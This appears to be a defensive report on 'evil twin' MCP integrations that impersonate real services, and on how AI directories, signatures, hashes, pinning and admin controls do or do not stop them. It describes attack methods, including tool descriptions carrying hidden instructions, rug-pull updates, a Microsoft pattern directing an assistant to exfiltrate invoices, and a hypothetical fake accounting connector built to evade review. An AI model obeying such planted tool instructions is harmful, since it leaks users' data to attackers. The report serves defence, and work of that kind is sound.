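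Before a user connects a Community integration, Claude shows a reminder that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth. Anthropic tells users to connect only to developers they trust. This is sensible advice, but it leaves users to work out who the publisher is, and an evil twin is designed to fool them.

Publishers can't apply for the Verified label. An automated assessment selects listings that look highly useful to Claude users, and reviewers then run a functional test of each tool. Listings that pass get a checkmark. Anthropic says that verification "isn't a security audit" or a guarantee of how the integration will perform, and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

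A functional test would catch a fake that lacks the functions it advertises, like FakeGit's Databricks server, but not a working twin. Because the assessment favours useful listings, a reviewer might never see a twin of a little-known service.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Connector verification* said Anthropic had reviewed Verified integrations "for quality and security". The current version says "quality and compatibility", which is more accurate, but people who learned the old meaning of the Verified checkmark may still take it as a sign of safety.

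Integrations that users add themselves, by entering a server's address, carry the Custom label, and Anthropic hasn't reviewed them. Anyone can create a link that opens Claude's form for adding one with the name and address already filled in. Anthropic says the form then shows a notice that the values came from an external link, and the user has to confirm them. The notice is useful, but a genuine company may send its customers the same kind of link. Anthropic also lets a company list a cautious version of its integration in the directory and give business customers a separate address for a version with more permissions. Users therefore can't tell from the Custom label whether they are connecting to a genuine company's private server or a twin.

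The labels have little effect once an integration is connected. A Community integration's tools have the same capabilities and access as any other's, apart from some interactive features that Anthropic reserves for Verified listings. Anthropic also automatically makes every directory entry, Community or Verified, eligible for Suggested Connectors, a feature in which Claude recommends an integration during a conversation. If a twin got past the automatic scan, Claude could suggest it to someone who had never searched for it.

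### Anthropic's rules on impersonation and ownership

The directory policy that Anthropic (2026) published in April does not mention impersonation by name, but two of its rules come close. One forbids infringing other people's intellectual property, and the other forbids tool descriptions that cause confusion with other software in Anthropic's directories. A twin that copies a company's name and logo would probably break the first rule. The second applies only if the genuine integration is already in a directory, and attackers often choose products with no official version there, as they did with Postmark and Clawdbot.

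The policy also requires developers to verify that they own or control every domain and service their software connects to. Anthropic adds that a server must call the publisher's own service or one it legitimately acts for, and that the server's domain "should match your service". These are good rules for keeping out twins, but Anthropic doesn't require publishers to give technical proof that they control a domain. It relies on what they declare and what the scan or a reviewer notices.

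According to Anthropic, the submission form requires publishers to state whether the underlying service is their own, a partner's that they use with permission, or a third party's that they don't control. They also give a company name and website, and accept seven policy statements. The ownership question might make a careless developer realise that they lack permission, but a criminal would falsely claim to own the service.

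Reviewers check some kinds of ownership. For example, publishers can list web addresses that Claude may open without asking the user, and reviewers remove any that the publisher doesn't own. But this check covers links that open in the user's browser, not where the server sends the data it receives.

Publishers also promise in the Anthropic directory terms that they hold the necessary rights and that their information is accurate. Anthropic can remove a listing at any time for any reason. These terms make it easy to act against a twin once someone has recognised it, but the promises won't deter a publisher who gave a false name.

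Anthropic's safety rules deal largely with the text a server gives the model. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions, direct Claude to call other software the user didn't ask for, or try to override Claude's standing instructions. It also rejects tools that combine reading and writing, because Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time. These rules make tool poisoning harder, but they would not reveal a line of code on a remote server that copies each message to an outsider.

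Anthropic controls a published listing's name more tightly than the software behind it. It reviews a connector again if the publisher changes the display name, and holds other edits to the listing until a reviewer approves them. An attacker therefore can't get a harmless "Invoice Helper" approved and then rename it after a well-known accounting company without another review. In July 2026, however, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that developers could change a connector's tools without resubmitting it and that there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic's policy mentions ongoing reviews, but its terms say the company is not obliged to monitor what it lists.

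### How OpenAI reviews its directory

OpenAI asks for more evidence of who the publisher is. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the process for a plugin that connects to an MCP server:

1. The publisher verifies its identity as an individual or a business. The directory will show the name attached to that identity.
2. OpenAI issues a code, which the publisher must place at a set address on the server's domain or an eligible parent domain.
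3. OpenAI connects to the server and automatically scans its tools.
4. The publisher supplies a test account, a video and eight test cases. In five of these the plugin should do what the user asks, and in the other three it should not.
5. The review team tests the plugin and approves or rejects it. After approval, the publisher chooses when to release it.

OpenAI blocks a submission until the identity check, the domain check and the tool scan are complete, according to its July 2026 list of errors. Reviewers can also reject a publisher whose verified identity doesn't match the plugin, as OpenAI's *Submit plugins* explains. This comparison matters because an attacker could pass the identity check honestly, as the owner of a small, unknown company, and then submit a plugin named after someone else's product.

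The functional tests provide weaker evidence than their number suggests. The publisher writes the test cases, records the video and sets up the account the reviewers use. OpenAI's example of a negative case is a notes plugin that receives a request to transfer $100, which tests whether the plugin stays within its stated purpose. A malicious server could pass all eight cases and still copy the data. It could also detect the test account and copy nothing during review.

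OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid impersonation, copycat designs, and plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to another company's service. The rule on unofficial connectors may be more useful against evil twins, because a reviewer can apply it without proving bad intent.

That protection can also keep out the many unofficial integrations that are honest, including some that fill a gap the company itself has left. Tomek Korbak's Oura server is one example, and a plugin like it would have trouble getting into OpenAI's directory without Oura's permission. Users who want such a tool have to look elsewhere, quite possibly in an open directory that also lists fakes.

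OpenAI also bans tool names with promotional words such as "best" or "official", and descriptions meant to make the model choose one plugin over another. These rules address Qiao and colleagues' finding that slightly more enthusiastic wording could attract most of the requests.

After publication, OpenAI rescans the tools daily and judges each changed tool separately, so one suspicious change need not hold up the others. If OpenAI holds back a change, the publisher can appeal to a human reviewer.

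Automated checks also sometimes block safe integrations. In *MCP connector rejected with {“detail”:”Connector is not safe”}*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply on the company's behalf acknowledged that the safety scanner was wrongly blocking some connectors, including ones that only read a company's internal directory. OpenAI planned to send such cases to an internal review instead.

### What control of a domain proves

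The official MCP Registry is an open catalogue, separate from Anthropic's directory. Like npm's scopes, its namespaces reserve a prefix in an integration's name for one publisher. To use a prefix based on a domain, the publisher has to prove control of that domain. Anthropic mentions two forms of proof, a file at a standard address on the website and a record in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Normally only someone who manages a domain can add DNS records for it.

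This shows only that the publisher controlled the domain when registering the name. Suppose an accounting service called Ledgerfield owns a domain under that name. An attacker can't claim the matching prefix without getting into Ledgerfield's website or domain settings. But the attacker can buy a similar domain, perhaps with "connect" or "app" added, and pass the same test because they do control that domain. OpenAI's domain check has the same limit.

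Users therefore benefit only if they know the right domain and compare it with the one in the integration's name. That is still much easier than judging a page of copied text, a download count or a list of contributors. The npm package postmark-mcp had no domain in its name, so users couldn't make this comparison.

Control of a domain doesn't show that the tool works or is safe. Anthropic also doesn't make a server discoverable in Claude just because the Registry lists it. A publisher who wants to appear in both has to submit to both, and only the Registry requires technical proof that the publisher controls the domain.

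### Eleven marketplaces and a test server

Many other catalogues are open to almost anyone. In a 2026 test, the security company OX Security submitted a harmless proof of concept for a malicious MCP server to 11 marketplaces. Nine accepted it, according to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. OX Security's summary for security managers, *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, adds that none of the nine reviewed it first.

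The test server was harmless, so a marketplace that scanned only for damaging code might have been right to let it through. This limitation matters little if nine of the marketplaces did no review at all. The test also doesn't show how many people would have installed the server, or whether a marketplace would have noticed a copied company name. Island's discovery of more than 600 FakeGit listings on such sites is better evidence that attackers already exploit them.

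Even checking the publisher at the time of listing would not protect users if an attacker later tampered with that publisher's server. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that the directory MCP.so could leak server owners' tokens, which would let an attacker insert malicious content into a genuine server.

OX Security advises users to install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's MCP registry. This would keep users away from the worst catalogues, but they would still need to find out what a given source has verified.

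### The dispute over how MCP starts programs

The marketplace test was part of a wider dispute between OX Security and Anthropic. To start a local MCP server, an assistant runs a command from its settings. OX Security considers this a design flaw in Anthropic's official developer kits, because a product that lets outsiders influence those settings may let them run commands on the computer. OX Security reports its researchers ran commands on six live services and that their work led to ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

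OX Security wanted Anthropic to change the kits themselves, for example by allowing only certain commands. Anthropic declined. According to OX Security, the company called the behaviour "expected", described the way MCP starts programs as a secure default, and said developers are responsible for checking what goes into the command. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two widely used developer toolkits, also told OX Security that the behaviour was by design.

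OX Security's case is strongest where the user never chose to run anything. It reports that in the code editor Windsurf, text planted for the assistant to read could lead to a command running on the computer without any action from the user. Fixing this in the official kits would protect more people than asking every developer to fix it.

The proposed change would help much less against evil twins. Someone who installs a local email server wants its program to run, and an approved command can start a malicious program as easily as a genuine one. OX Security's list of vulnerabilities includes Upsonic, a product whose list of allowed commands could be bypassed through npx and npm, which many genuine servers use to start. Someone still has to find out who published the program, whether or not Anthropic changes the kits.

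### How companies control ChatGPT integrations

After a directory approves an integration, a company's administrator may add another layer of approval, but the default settings depend on the subscription. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* says that apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, while new plugins and apps are generally off by default in Enterprise and Edu. In a small company on the Business plan, OpenAI's directory review could therefore be the only review an app receives before employees can use it.

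Companies can also add custom apps, which don't go through OpenAI's directory. On the Business plan, only administrators and owners can create and publish them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can allow selected members to connect a custom MCP server and test it privately, but only administrators and owners can publish it to the rest of the workspace. OpenAI makes the company responsible for checking that the server is safe and suitable.

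If a developer privately tests a twin with a real work account, the twin's publisher may receive data and a token before anyone else in the company has considered the app. A test account with invented records would avoid this.

For each app, administrators have three separate controls:

| Control | What it determines | Example for an email app |
|---|---|---|
| App access | Who can use the app | Only the finance team |
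| Actions | What the app can do | Search and read messages, but not send them |
| Permissions | When ChatGPT asks first | Before every action |

Changing one of an administrator's settings for an app doesn't change the others. If the administrator sets the app to ask before every action, employees can still use all its enabled actions by agreeing to the prompts, but if the administrator turns off sending, no employee can approve it. Turning off an action is a firmer limit than requiring a prompt, especially with an evil twin, because the employee answering the prompt thinks the app is genuine.

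Some apps don't offer controls for individual actions, so administrators can only allow or block the whole app. The permission settings apply only to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In Workspace Agents, which companies build for particular jobs, the person who builds the agent decides which actions it can take and when it needs approval.

App developers keep adding actions, so administrators need a rule for ones that don't exist yet. OpenAI offers three:

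- **Enable all new actions** accepts anything the app gains later.
- **Only enable new read actions** accepts later actions for retrieving information, but not ones that change something.
- **Disable new actions** keeps all later additions off. Actions that were already on stay on.

The middle setting is a reasonable compromise for a genuine app, but it protects less against a twin than its name suggests, because a search is a read action and still sends the server whatever text the assistant includes in it. Even "Disable new actions" would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which changed what an existing action did.

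Administrators can also limit which accounts employees connect, for example by accepting only email addresses on the company's own domain. This keeps personal accounts out of the workspace, but it doesn't verify who runs the app, so an employee could still connect a twin using an approved work account.

### A second approval from the service itself

The outside service may require its own approval. Some actions in ChatGPT's apps for Outlook, Teams and SharePoint need consent from the company's administrator for Microsoft Entra, which controls sign-ins and access. This may not be the person who administers ChatGPT. OpenAI tells the Entra administrator to check that the consent screen shows the right organisation and the verified OpenAI application before accepting.

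Administrators can't accept some permissions on the screen and refuse others. To leave out a required permission, they have to go back to ChatGPT and disable every action that needs it, including actions in other Microsoft apps that share the request. Administrators in a hurry may find it easier to accept everything.

Granting access in Entra and turning on actions in ChatGPT are separate steps, and neither triggers the other. This gives a company two chances to catch a mistake, unless the two administrators each assume the other has checked the publisher. If a twin requested access to the company's mailboxes directly, the request would come from its own application, not OpenAI's, so the application's identity on the consent screen is worth checking.

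### Company allowlists

An allowlist is a set of integrations that an organisation permits, while everything else is blocked or must be requested. Anthropic doesn't provide separate directories for individual organisations, so companies that want a curated set for Claude have to build it from administrator controls and custom connectors.

In Claude, an owner then adds the integration to the organisation and can limit it to certain groups. Each member usually connects their own account. Owners can set the integration's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Blocking them makes the integration read-only. On Team plans, members who can't enable an integration themselves can use a "Request" button to ask the owners for it.

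Requests are convenient for everyone, but approving them could easily become a formality. An owner might approve a request because they recognise the product's name and know the colleague who asked, though neither is evidence of who published the integration.

Dartmouth, a US university, has a more formal process. It makes Claude integrations available only on request and treats each one as a new data pipeline. Its technology staff assess each integration's security risk and whether it fits university policies. Once they approve it, other users can install it without another review unless its scope changes.

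Reviewing an integration once for everybody saves a lot of work, and specialists are more likely than individual users to review it properly. The exception for changes in scope is harder to apply, because integrations change often, as PromptArmor found, and a malicious publisher will try to hide the change that matters.

A company usually has a contract with the service it wants to connect, so its administrator can ask that service whether it published the integration. This gives administrators an advantage over directories, which deal with thousands of publishers they don't know.

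### A fake accounting connector

To see how these processes compare, suppose an attacker creates a fake connector for Ledgerfield, the accounting service from the earlier example. Ledgerfield lets outside developers build on its service but has not released an MCP server. The attacker sets up a remote server on a domain similar to Ledgerfield's, copies its name and logo, and writes accurate tool descriptions. The connector correctly finds and drafts invoices but also keeps a copy of everything it handles. It doesn't make payments because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI normally accepts integrations that transfer money.

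In an open directory, the attacker might only have to fill in a form, or publish a project page and wait for the directory to copy it. If the directory resembles the nine in OX Security's test, nobody checks the publisher, the tools or their safety. The listing then shows only that the connector exists. Ledgerfield could ask the directory to remove the listing, but would have to find it first.

Anthropic's directory is harder to get into. The attacker has to give a company name and website, and falsely declare that the underlying service is their own. The tool descriptions accurately describe what the tools do, so a scan of the text may find nothing wrong. If the scan also misses the false identity, the connector appears with a Community label, and Claude can suggest it to someone who asks about unpaid invoices. In a Verified review, the tools would pass the functional test because they work.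 A reviewer would have the best chance of catching the twin by comparing the server's domain with the one on Ledgerfield's own website.

OpenAI would require a verified identity and a code on the server's domain. An attacker with a small registered company could pass both checks under that company's name. Reviewers could still reject the connector, even if they saw no sign of theft, because the company's name didn't match Ledgerfield's or because of the rule against unofficial connectors. If the attacker claimed to be Ledgerfield's authorised partner, the reviewers would have to contact Ledgerfield or take the attacker's word for it.

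Suppose an employee in a company's finance department asks an administrator to add the connector to the allowlist. The administrator calls the support number on the company's Ledgerfield contract, learns that no official connector exists, and rejects the request without anyone having to read code.

A less careful administrator might see the listing in a directory, try the connector on three invoices, find that it works and approve it for the whole department. Employees would trust the connector more than if they had found it themselves, because their company had approved it. Making it read-only would prevent it from drafting false invoices, but the attacker would still receive every invoice it read.

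## Tying an approval to a publisher and a version

An approval protects against later changes only if it applies to exactly what someone examined. Many products tie it to something less specific, such as a name or a web address. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe this flaw in the code editor Cursor, which asked users to approve each MCP server in a project's settings file but recorded only the entry's name. An attacker who could edit a shared project could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless command, then put a different command under the same name. Cursor ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

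Check Point, the researchers' company, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a new version on 29 July. When the researchers tested that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

The fix covers the entry but not the software it points to. If the entry tells the computer to fetch the newest version of a package, the publisher can replace all the code without changing the entry.

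### Pinning the package

Pinning closes this gap for local servers. The user names an exact version in the settings, and the launch program fetches that version instead of the newest one. In current versions of Cursor, upgrading then requires editing the entry, which also triggers a prompt.

How well a pin protects against later changes depends on what it names. The security newsletter tl;dr sec covers the same problem in GitHub Actions, the reusable components that developers use to automate software builds. A publisher can move a label such as "v1" to different code, so a reliable pin has to name a hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from the code and changes if any part of the code changes. In one check of 100 code repositories, only 7 had pinned all their actions to hashes, and 51 had pinned none. Developers evidently skip pinning even where it is available, and ordinary users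 of AI assistants seem unlikely to do better.

Code pinned by its hash can still change in practice if it loads unpinned components. A server can also download more code after it starts, as the fake cryptocurrency servers did. A pin therefore works best when the server's components are also pinned and a sandbox limits which addresses the server can contact.

Someone eventually has to update the pinned version. Boomi, which sells software for connecting business systems, argues that updates should be deliberate and require review. If an administrator raises the version number every month without looking at what changed, pinning only delays a malicious update.

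### Hashes of tool descriptions

A client can also compute a hash of each tool's name, description and input format when the user approves the tool, then recompute the hash whenever it fetches the tool list. This works for remote servers as well as local ones, because the client always receives the full text of the definitions.

Microsoft describes an attack that such a comparison would catch. A finance team's assistant uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. An update to the server keeps the tool's name and visible summary but adds instructions to its description, directing the assistant to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next call. In configurations that don't require a new approval, the new description takes effect immediately. A client that had stored the old hash would find a mismatch and could stop before the model read the new instructions.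 Microsoft presents this as a pattern and names no victim. It advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to an assistant's standing instructions.

SEP-1766, a proposed change to MCP, would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record from a project that had already built much the same thing. A malicious server could publish a new hash along with its new text, so the protection comes from the client keeping the old hash, which it can do without any change to MCP.

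### How ETDI works

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler propose adding digital signatures to this comparison. ETDI stands for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. A digital signature relies on a pair of keys: the publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The procedure has five steps:

1. **The publisher creates the keys.** It keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to clients, for example through a trusted registry or inside the assistant application.
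2. **The publisher signs each tool's definition.** The signature covers the name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The definition can also include a hash of the API contract, a document describing the requests the publisher's service accepts and the answers it gives.
3. **The client checks the signature** against the public key of the publisher named in the definition. If the signature is invalid or missing, the client can hide the tool, warn the user or block it.
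4. **The user approves the tool, and the client stores a record.** The record contains the tool's identifier, version number and permissions, plus a hash of the definition.
5. **The client compares later definitions with the record.** It asks the user again if the version number has gone up, or if the number is the same but the hash is different. If the number has gone down, the client logs a warning and follows whatever policy its developer has set.

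The project's design document, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, illustrates this with a weather tool that a user approves at version 1.0. If the server later offers version 2.0, the client prompts the user for a new approval. If the server offers an altered definition still marked 1.0, the signature check fails and the client raises an alarm.

That last outcome holds only if whoever altered the definition didn't have the private key. In a rug pull, the publisher has the key and can give the altered version 1.0 a new, valid signature, so only a comparison with the stored hash reveals the change. The paper's sample code makes that comparison, so developers would do better to follow the code than the design document's diagram.

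In the sample code, if a definition arrives with a lower version number and the client's policy allows it, the client records the definition as approved without asking the user. A publisher could then add new instructions to a tool by giving it a lower version number, such as 0.9. The paper describes the code as simplified, and this gap is easy to fix by having the client ask again whenever the hash differs, whatever the version number.

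A more serious limitation is that ETDI can miss a change to a tool's code. In the paper's own example of a rug pull, the publisher of a "Daily Wallpaper" tool changes its code so that it also uploads financial documents, but still calls it version 1.0. If the publisher leaves the definition alone, the signature remains valid, the hash matches and the client doesn't ask for a new approval. ETDI's rules require a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest publisher can ignore them. Hashing the API contract doesn't help, because a hidden upload need not change the contract. A sandbox that enforced the approved permissions might keep the tool away from the documents, but it could do that without signatures.

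In an extended version of ETDI, an identity provider (a service that vouches for accounts) issues tokens tied to a particular tool and version. A policy engine can also refuse individual calls, for instance because of the time of day or the sensitivity of the data. These checks could limit what an approved twin receives, but they would slow down every call, and somebody would have to write and maintain the policies.

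ETDI is a proposal with a prototype, which the researchers built by modifying MCP's Python developer kit to show that the design is feasible. Their paper reports no trials against attacks, timing measurements or user tests. They acknowledge that publishers would have to manage keys securely and that it would be difficult to design approval prompts people can understand.

The modified kit is available as a separate package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, and existing MCP servers work with it unchanged. This makes adoption easier, but many servers will have no signatures. If a client accepts those servers, a twin's publisher can leave the signature out.

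### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed this exact definition, but not who that person is. The attacker behind the fake Ledgerfield connector could create a key pair, write "Ledgerfield" in the publisher field and sign everything correctly. If the client took the public key from the attacker's server, the signature would be valid.

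*ETDI* calls simple impersonation "computationally infeasible" without the genuine publisher's private key. That is true if the client already has the real Ledgerfield's public key and knows that it belongs to Ledgerfield. Someone has to establish whose key it is, because a mathematical check can't. A registry could tie each key to a web domain, but the attacker could register a key for a similar domain, as with namespaces.

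Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation for a signing tool, clearly distinguishes a correct signature from a trusted publisher. A server with a correct signature from an unknown key gets the verdict "untrusted publisher". It gets the verdict "ok" only if the key is also on a list of trusted publishers. An administrator could fill such a list by asking each company for its key through an existing contract, which is slow but identifies the publisher much more reliably than a name in a directory.

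A list of known keys can't help if the genuine company hasn't released a signed integration. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so npm would have had no genuine signature to compare with the copy's.

Signatures are better at showing that an integration still comes from the same source. If an attacker takes over an abandoned package without obtaining its old key, the next version will fail the signature check. But the check will still pass if the original publisher sells the project along with the key, and users may never learn that the owner has changed.

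### Three cases compared

The measures give different results depending on when an integration becomes malicious and where its code runs.

| Measure | Twin that is malicious from the start | Local package whose code changes | Remote server whose code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning the package | Preserves the malicious version | Blocks the change | Has no package to pin |
| Hash of the description | Matches | Matches | Matches |
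| Signed definition | Fails only if the client knows the real company's key | Stays valid | Stays valid |
| Renewed consent | Has nothing to trigger it | Works if a new package version triggers it | Has nothing to trigger it |

The second and third columns assume that the publisher leaves the tool's description unchanged.

If a twin is malicious from the start, everything the client stores at approval describes the twin, so later comparisons only confirm that the user still has the same malicious software. A signature can help if the twin supposedly comes from a company whose key the client has. Otherwise, someone has to identify the publisher before approving anything.

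Version 1.0.16 of the package postmark-mcp, the first malicious version, changed the local code but not the definition of the tool for sending email. A hash of that definition would have stayed the same, so a client that relied on the hash would have gone on sending email. A signature on the definition would not have detected the change either.

A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed on it and avoided the theft. Pinning would not have protected someone who first installed 1.0.16, because it would have kept them on the version that carried out the theft.

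Pinning would also have let a reviewer compare the two versions easily, since the malicious change was only one line. Koi reported the package eight days after the malicious version came out, so a company that held back every new version for two weeks would have heard about the theft before upgrading. This policy would also delay urgent security fixes, so the company would need a way to make exceptions.

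If Postmark's imitator had run a remote server, the user would have had no local package to pin. The user could have pinned the server's address, but the publisher could still have changed the program behind it. OpenAI requires no new submission for such a change if it fits the published definitions. Developers need this freedom to fix bugs quickly, but a malicious one can use it to start copying messages.

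If a company can get a remote server's code, it can run a pinned copy on its own machines and handle it like a local server. Otherwise, it has to limit what the server receives and watch for signs of misuse.

Most existing defences concentrate on tools. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared published defences for MCP and found persistent gaps in the host application, the network connection and the software supply chain. Hashing and signing tool definitions is useful, but it would mostly strengthen the protection of tools, which already get the most attention.

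### What MCP and the main products had adopted by late 2026

By late 2026, MCP had no standard way to sign tool definitions, compare their hashes or renew a user's consent. The list of changes for the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes none of these, and in late November MCP's official index of proposals showed none of them as accepted or final.

The July revision makes comparison a little easier. Servers should now return their tools in a consistent order, so a client that hashes the whole list will raise fewer false alarms. A server must also state how long the client may treat the list as fresh, and clients can subscribe to notices of changes. But the publisher controls both the time limit and the notices, so it is safer for a client to fetch the list on its own schedule.

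MCP's developers have put more work into authentication. Each revision since the launch has changed the authentication rules (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The latest rules bar a client from using one authorization server's credentials with another. This helps keep credentials from reaching the wrong server, but a twin can have a properly configured authorization server of its own.

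A Server Card, a new feature, is a document that gives a remote server's identity and address. According to *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026), the card deliberately leaves out the tools, so it doesn't provide fixed tool definitions and clients still have to request them from the live server. The official MCP Registry doesn't fill this gap either, because it doesn't require publishers to sign their code (Real Python, 2026).

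Developers outside the project have proposed additions. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing tool definitions and every message. The proposal, first posted in March and revised in August, is still an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the body that sets internet standards. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, argues that MCP standardises messages but not trust, and proposes rules for which servers a host may use and which of their tools are allowed. Metere's work began with the need to let an assistant safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

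In the meantime, the major products have adopted different rules:

| Product | What the approval or listing is tied to | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The complete entry in the settings | Cursor asks the user again |
| ChatGPT, custom servers in company workspaces | A frozen copy of the tools and their inputs | An administrator reviews and publishes the update |
| ChatGPT, public directory | The last definitions that passed OpenAI's checks | New definitions replace them after automated checks |
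| Claude, remote servers | The server's address | Claude picks up new tools at the next connection |
| Claude, directory plugins | The last published version | Anthropic scans each update before publishing it |

ChatGPT's rule for company workspaces comes closest to renewed consent. Calls can fail when the live server is no longer compatible with OpenAI's frozen copy, which may make an incompatible change noticeable, but a hidden change in the code doesn't cause this failure.

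Claude applies a stricter rule to plugins than to remote servers. Anthropic validates and scans each new version of a directory plugin and keeps offering the previous version if the new one fails. It tells users not to expect this control for remote servers. In a notice on directory pages such as Anthropic's *GoPlus AgentGuard* (2026), it writes of the tools that it "cannot verify that they will work as intended or that they won't change".

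Claude keeps each connection tied to its original address, so a publisher can't move existing users to a new address by editing the directory listing. If the publisher changes the listed address, Anthropic shows the old connection as a custom one, and users have to add the integration again and sign in to switch.

Companies can add their own comparison by sending all MCP traffic through a gateway that sits between their assistants and the servers. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends one, along with a registry that pins tool definitions and detects changes. Much of this work will fall to companies anyway, because the July revision shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

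### How many reviews renewed consent would require

Renewed consent is useful only if somebody has time to read the requests. In PromptArmor's six-week study, 931 of 2,517 integrations changed, or 37%. At that rate, a firm that has 40 integrations and reviews each one that changes would carry out about 15 reviews in six weeks.

The firm could instead review an integration only when it goes from read-only to having a tool that can write. PromptArmor found 21 such cases. At that rate, the firm would do 0.33 reviews in six weeks for 40 integrations, or about one every 18 weeks.

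A rule in between would also cover new scopes and changed network addresses. PromptArmor counted 86 new scopes and 50 integrations with changed addresses. Adding the 21 integrations that gained write access gives a total of at most 157. The total is probably lower, because one integration can add several scopes, as Brex, a financial services company, did when it added 16.

| What triggers a review | Integrations affected in the study | Expected among 40 in six weeks |
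|---|---|---|
| Any recorded change | 931 | 14.8 |
| First write access, a new scope or a new address | At most 157 | At most 2.5 |
| First write access only | 21 | 0.3 |

These figures assume that the firm's integrations resemble a random sample of those in the study and keep changing at the same rate. A real firm would probably have more to review, because popular business products change often. PromptArmor recorded 310 separate changes for Datadog, 122 for Slack and 97 for GitHub. The figures also assume one review per integration in the six weeks. If the firm reviewed every change as it arrived, it would have several times as many requests.

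Fifteen reviews in six weeks seem manageable for a firm with security staff, since at half an hour each they would take about seven and a half hours. A small firm without specialists, or a single user, would probably fall into the habit of clicking "approve".

The write-access rule avoids that problem but misses many changes. By the end of June, 46% of ChatGPT's integrations and 55% of Claude's had at least one tool that could write, so the rule could never apply to them. Miro, an online whiteboard, went from 1 such tool to 15 without triggering the rule. The rule also doesn't cover the 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions in the study, any of which could have contained new instructions for the model.

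The rule in between seems the best choice for most firms, provided software compares the descriptions and sends only suspicious changes to a person. For local servers, a new package version should also trigger a review. PromptArmor's figures don't show how many reviews that would add, because the study didn't cover code.

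## Finding and revoking an evil twin

A firm that reviews every suspicious change to its integrations can still miss an evil twin, because a twin doesn't have to change. The firm then depends on someone noticing the twin another way, and on its access ending when the approval is withdrawn. Both assumptions are less reliable for remote servers, because the firm has no copy of the program and usually can't see its traffic.

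### Keeping an inventory

When a security company names a malicious integration, other organisations need to find out whether any of their staff use it. Island advises them to keep an inventory of each integration's source repository, commit (one saved state of the code), version and package hash. Staff can then check their own systems for a newly discovered fake within minutes. A name alone is too ambiguous. Postmark's genuine GitHub repository had the same name as the fake npm package, so an entry listing only "postmark-mcp" could refer to either.

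It also makes sense to record who approved the integration, which accounts it connects to, and which keys it holds. These details determine how much work it takes to remove a twin, though nobody needs them to spot one.

An inventory can only match fakes that someone has already identified, and it only covers integrations that someone recorded. Koi, which sells a product for this problem, says MCP servers are missing from companies' inventories because developers adopt AI tools on their own. That claim is plausible. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* notes that even when a company manages connectors centrally, employees can still connect additional services for their own use. The company's settings also don't cover employees' personal Claude or ChatGPT accounts.

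The company has no version or hash to record for a remote server, so the best identifier is the server's exact address. The displayed name is unreliable. If a custom connector's address is on a domain that matches a directory listing, Claude replaces the usual "Custom" label with the listed service's name and branding. Anthropic's example is a customer's own workspace address at Workato, which sells automation software. If a listed service lets any customer run a server on its domain, an attacker's server there might get the same branding. The attacker's connector would then look genuine in an inventory that an administrator had copied from the displayed names.

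### Checking the real publisher's list

A company can also look up each integration in the supposed publisher's own documentation. After the email theft, Postmark published links to its official resources and told customers to avoid any package that claims to come from Postmark but isn't in its documentation.

This should be the first check, because it takes little effort and doesn't require reading code. It also works for remote servers, as long as someone compares the whole address. A customer who had asked Postmark about the npm package on the day it was released could have learned that it was unofficial.

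A mismatch doesn't prove malice, since honest unofficial integrations such as Tomek Korbak's Oura server would also fail the check. Some publishers have no list to check against, and official documentation sometimes points to the wrong package. A genuine integration that an attacker has compromised would still pass.

### What the logs contain

Tool-call logs record what an assistant sent to an integration and what came back. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, authorised administrators in eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces can obtain these logs, along with records of when users connected and disconnected apps. The workspace's settings determine how long these records last. On the smaller Business plan, administrators don't automatically get access to members' private conversations. Anthropic also logs the inputs and results of tool calls.

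These logs would help a company catch a spelling checker that received a whole conversation. In the postmark-mcp case, they would have given investigators a list of the emails that passed through the package, but they would not have shown the hidden recipient.

The outside service keeps its own log, and postmark-mcp's blind copies showed up there. A company can search that log for the attacker's domain only after someone has published it. Before then, the company could look for the same unfamiliar address on unrelated messages.

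A remote twin can avoid leaving even that trace by sending the email properly and saving a copy on its own server. The email service then records one ordinary message. It may also record the network address the request came from, which would belong to the twin's publisher. But legitimate integrations run by outside developers also use their own servers, so an unfamiliar address is only a reason to investigate further.

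### What network monitoring misses

Network monitoring is most useful against local servers. A security team would have reason to investigate a supposed trading tool that downloads an encrypted program seconds after it starts, as Apiiro's fake cryptocurrency servers did. But the team would probably have missed postmark-mcp, because it sent its messages only to Postmark, as the user expected.

When a twin runs on a remote server, the company may not see any traffic to it. ChatGPT's calls to the server come from OpenAI's published address ranges, according to OpenAI's *Authentication*, and Claude's come from Anthropic's cloud. On the company's own network, an employee using a twin therefore looks the same as one using the assistant for anything else.

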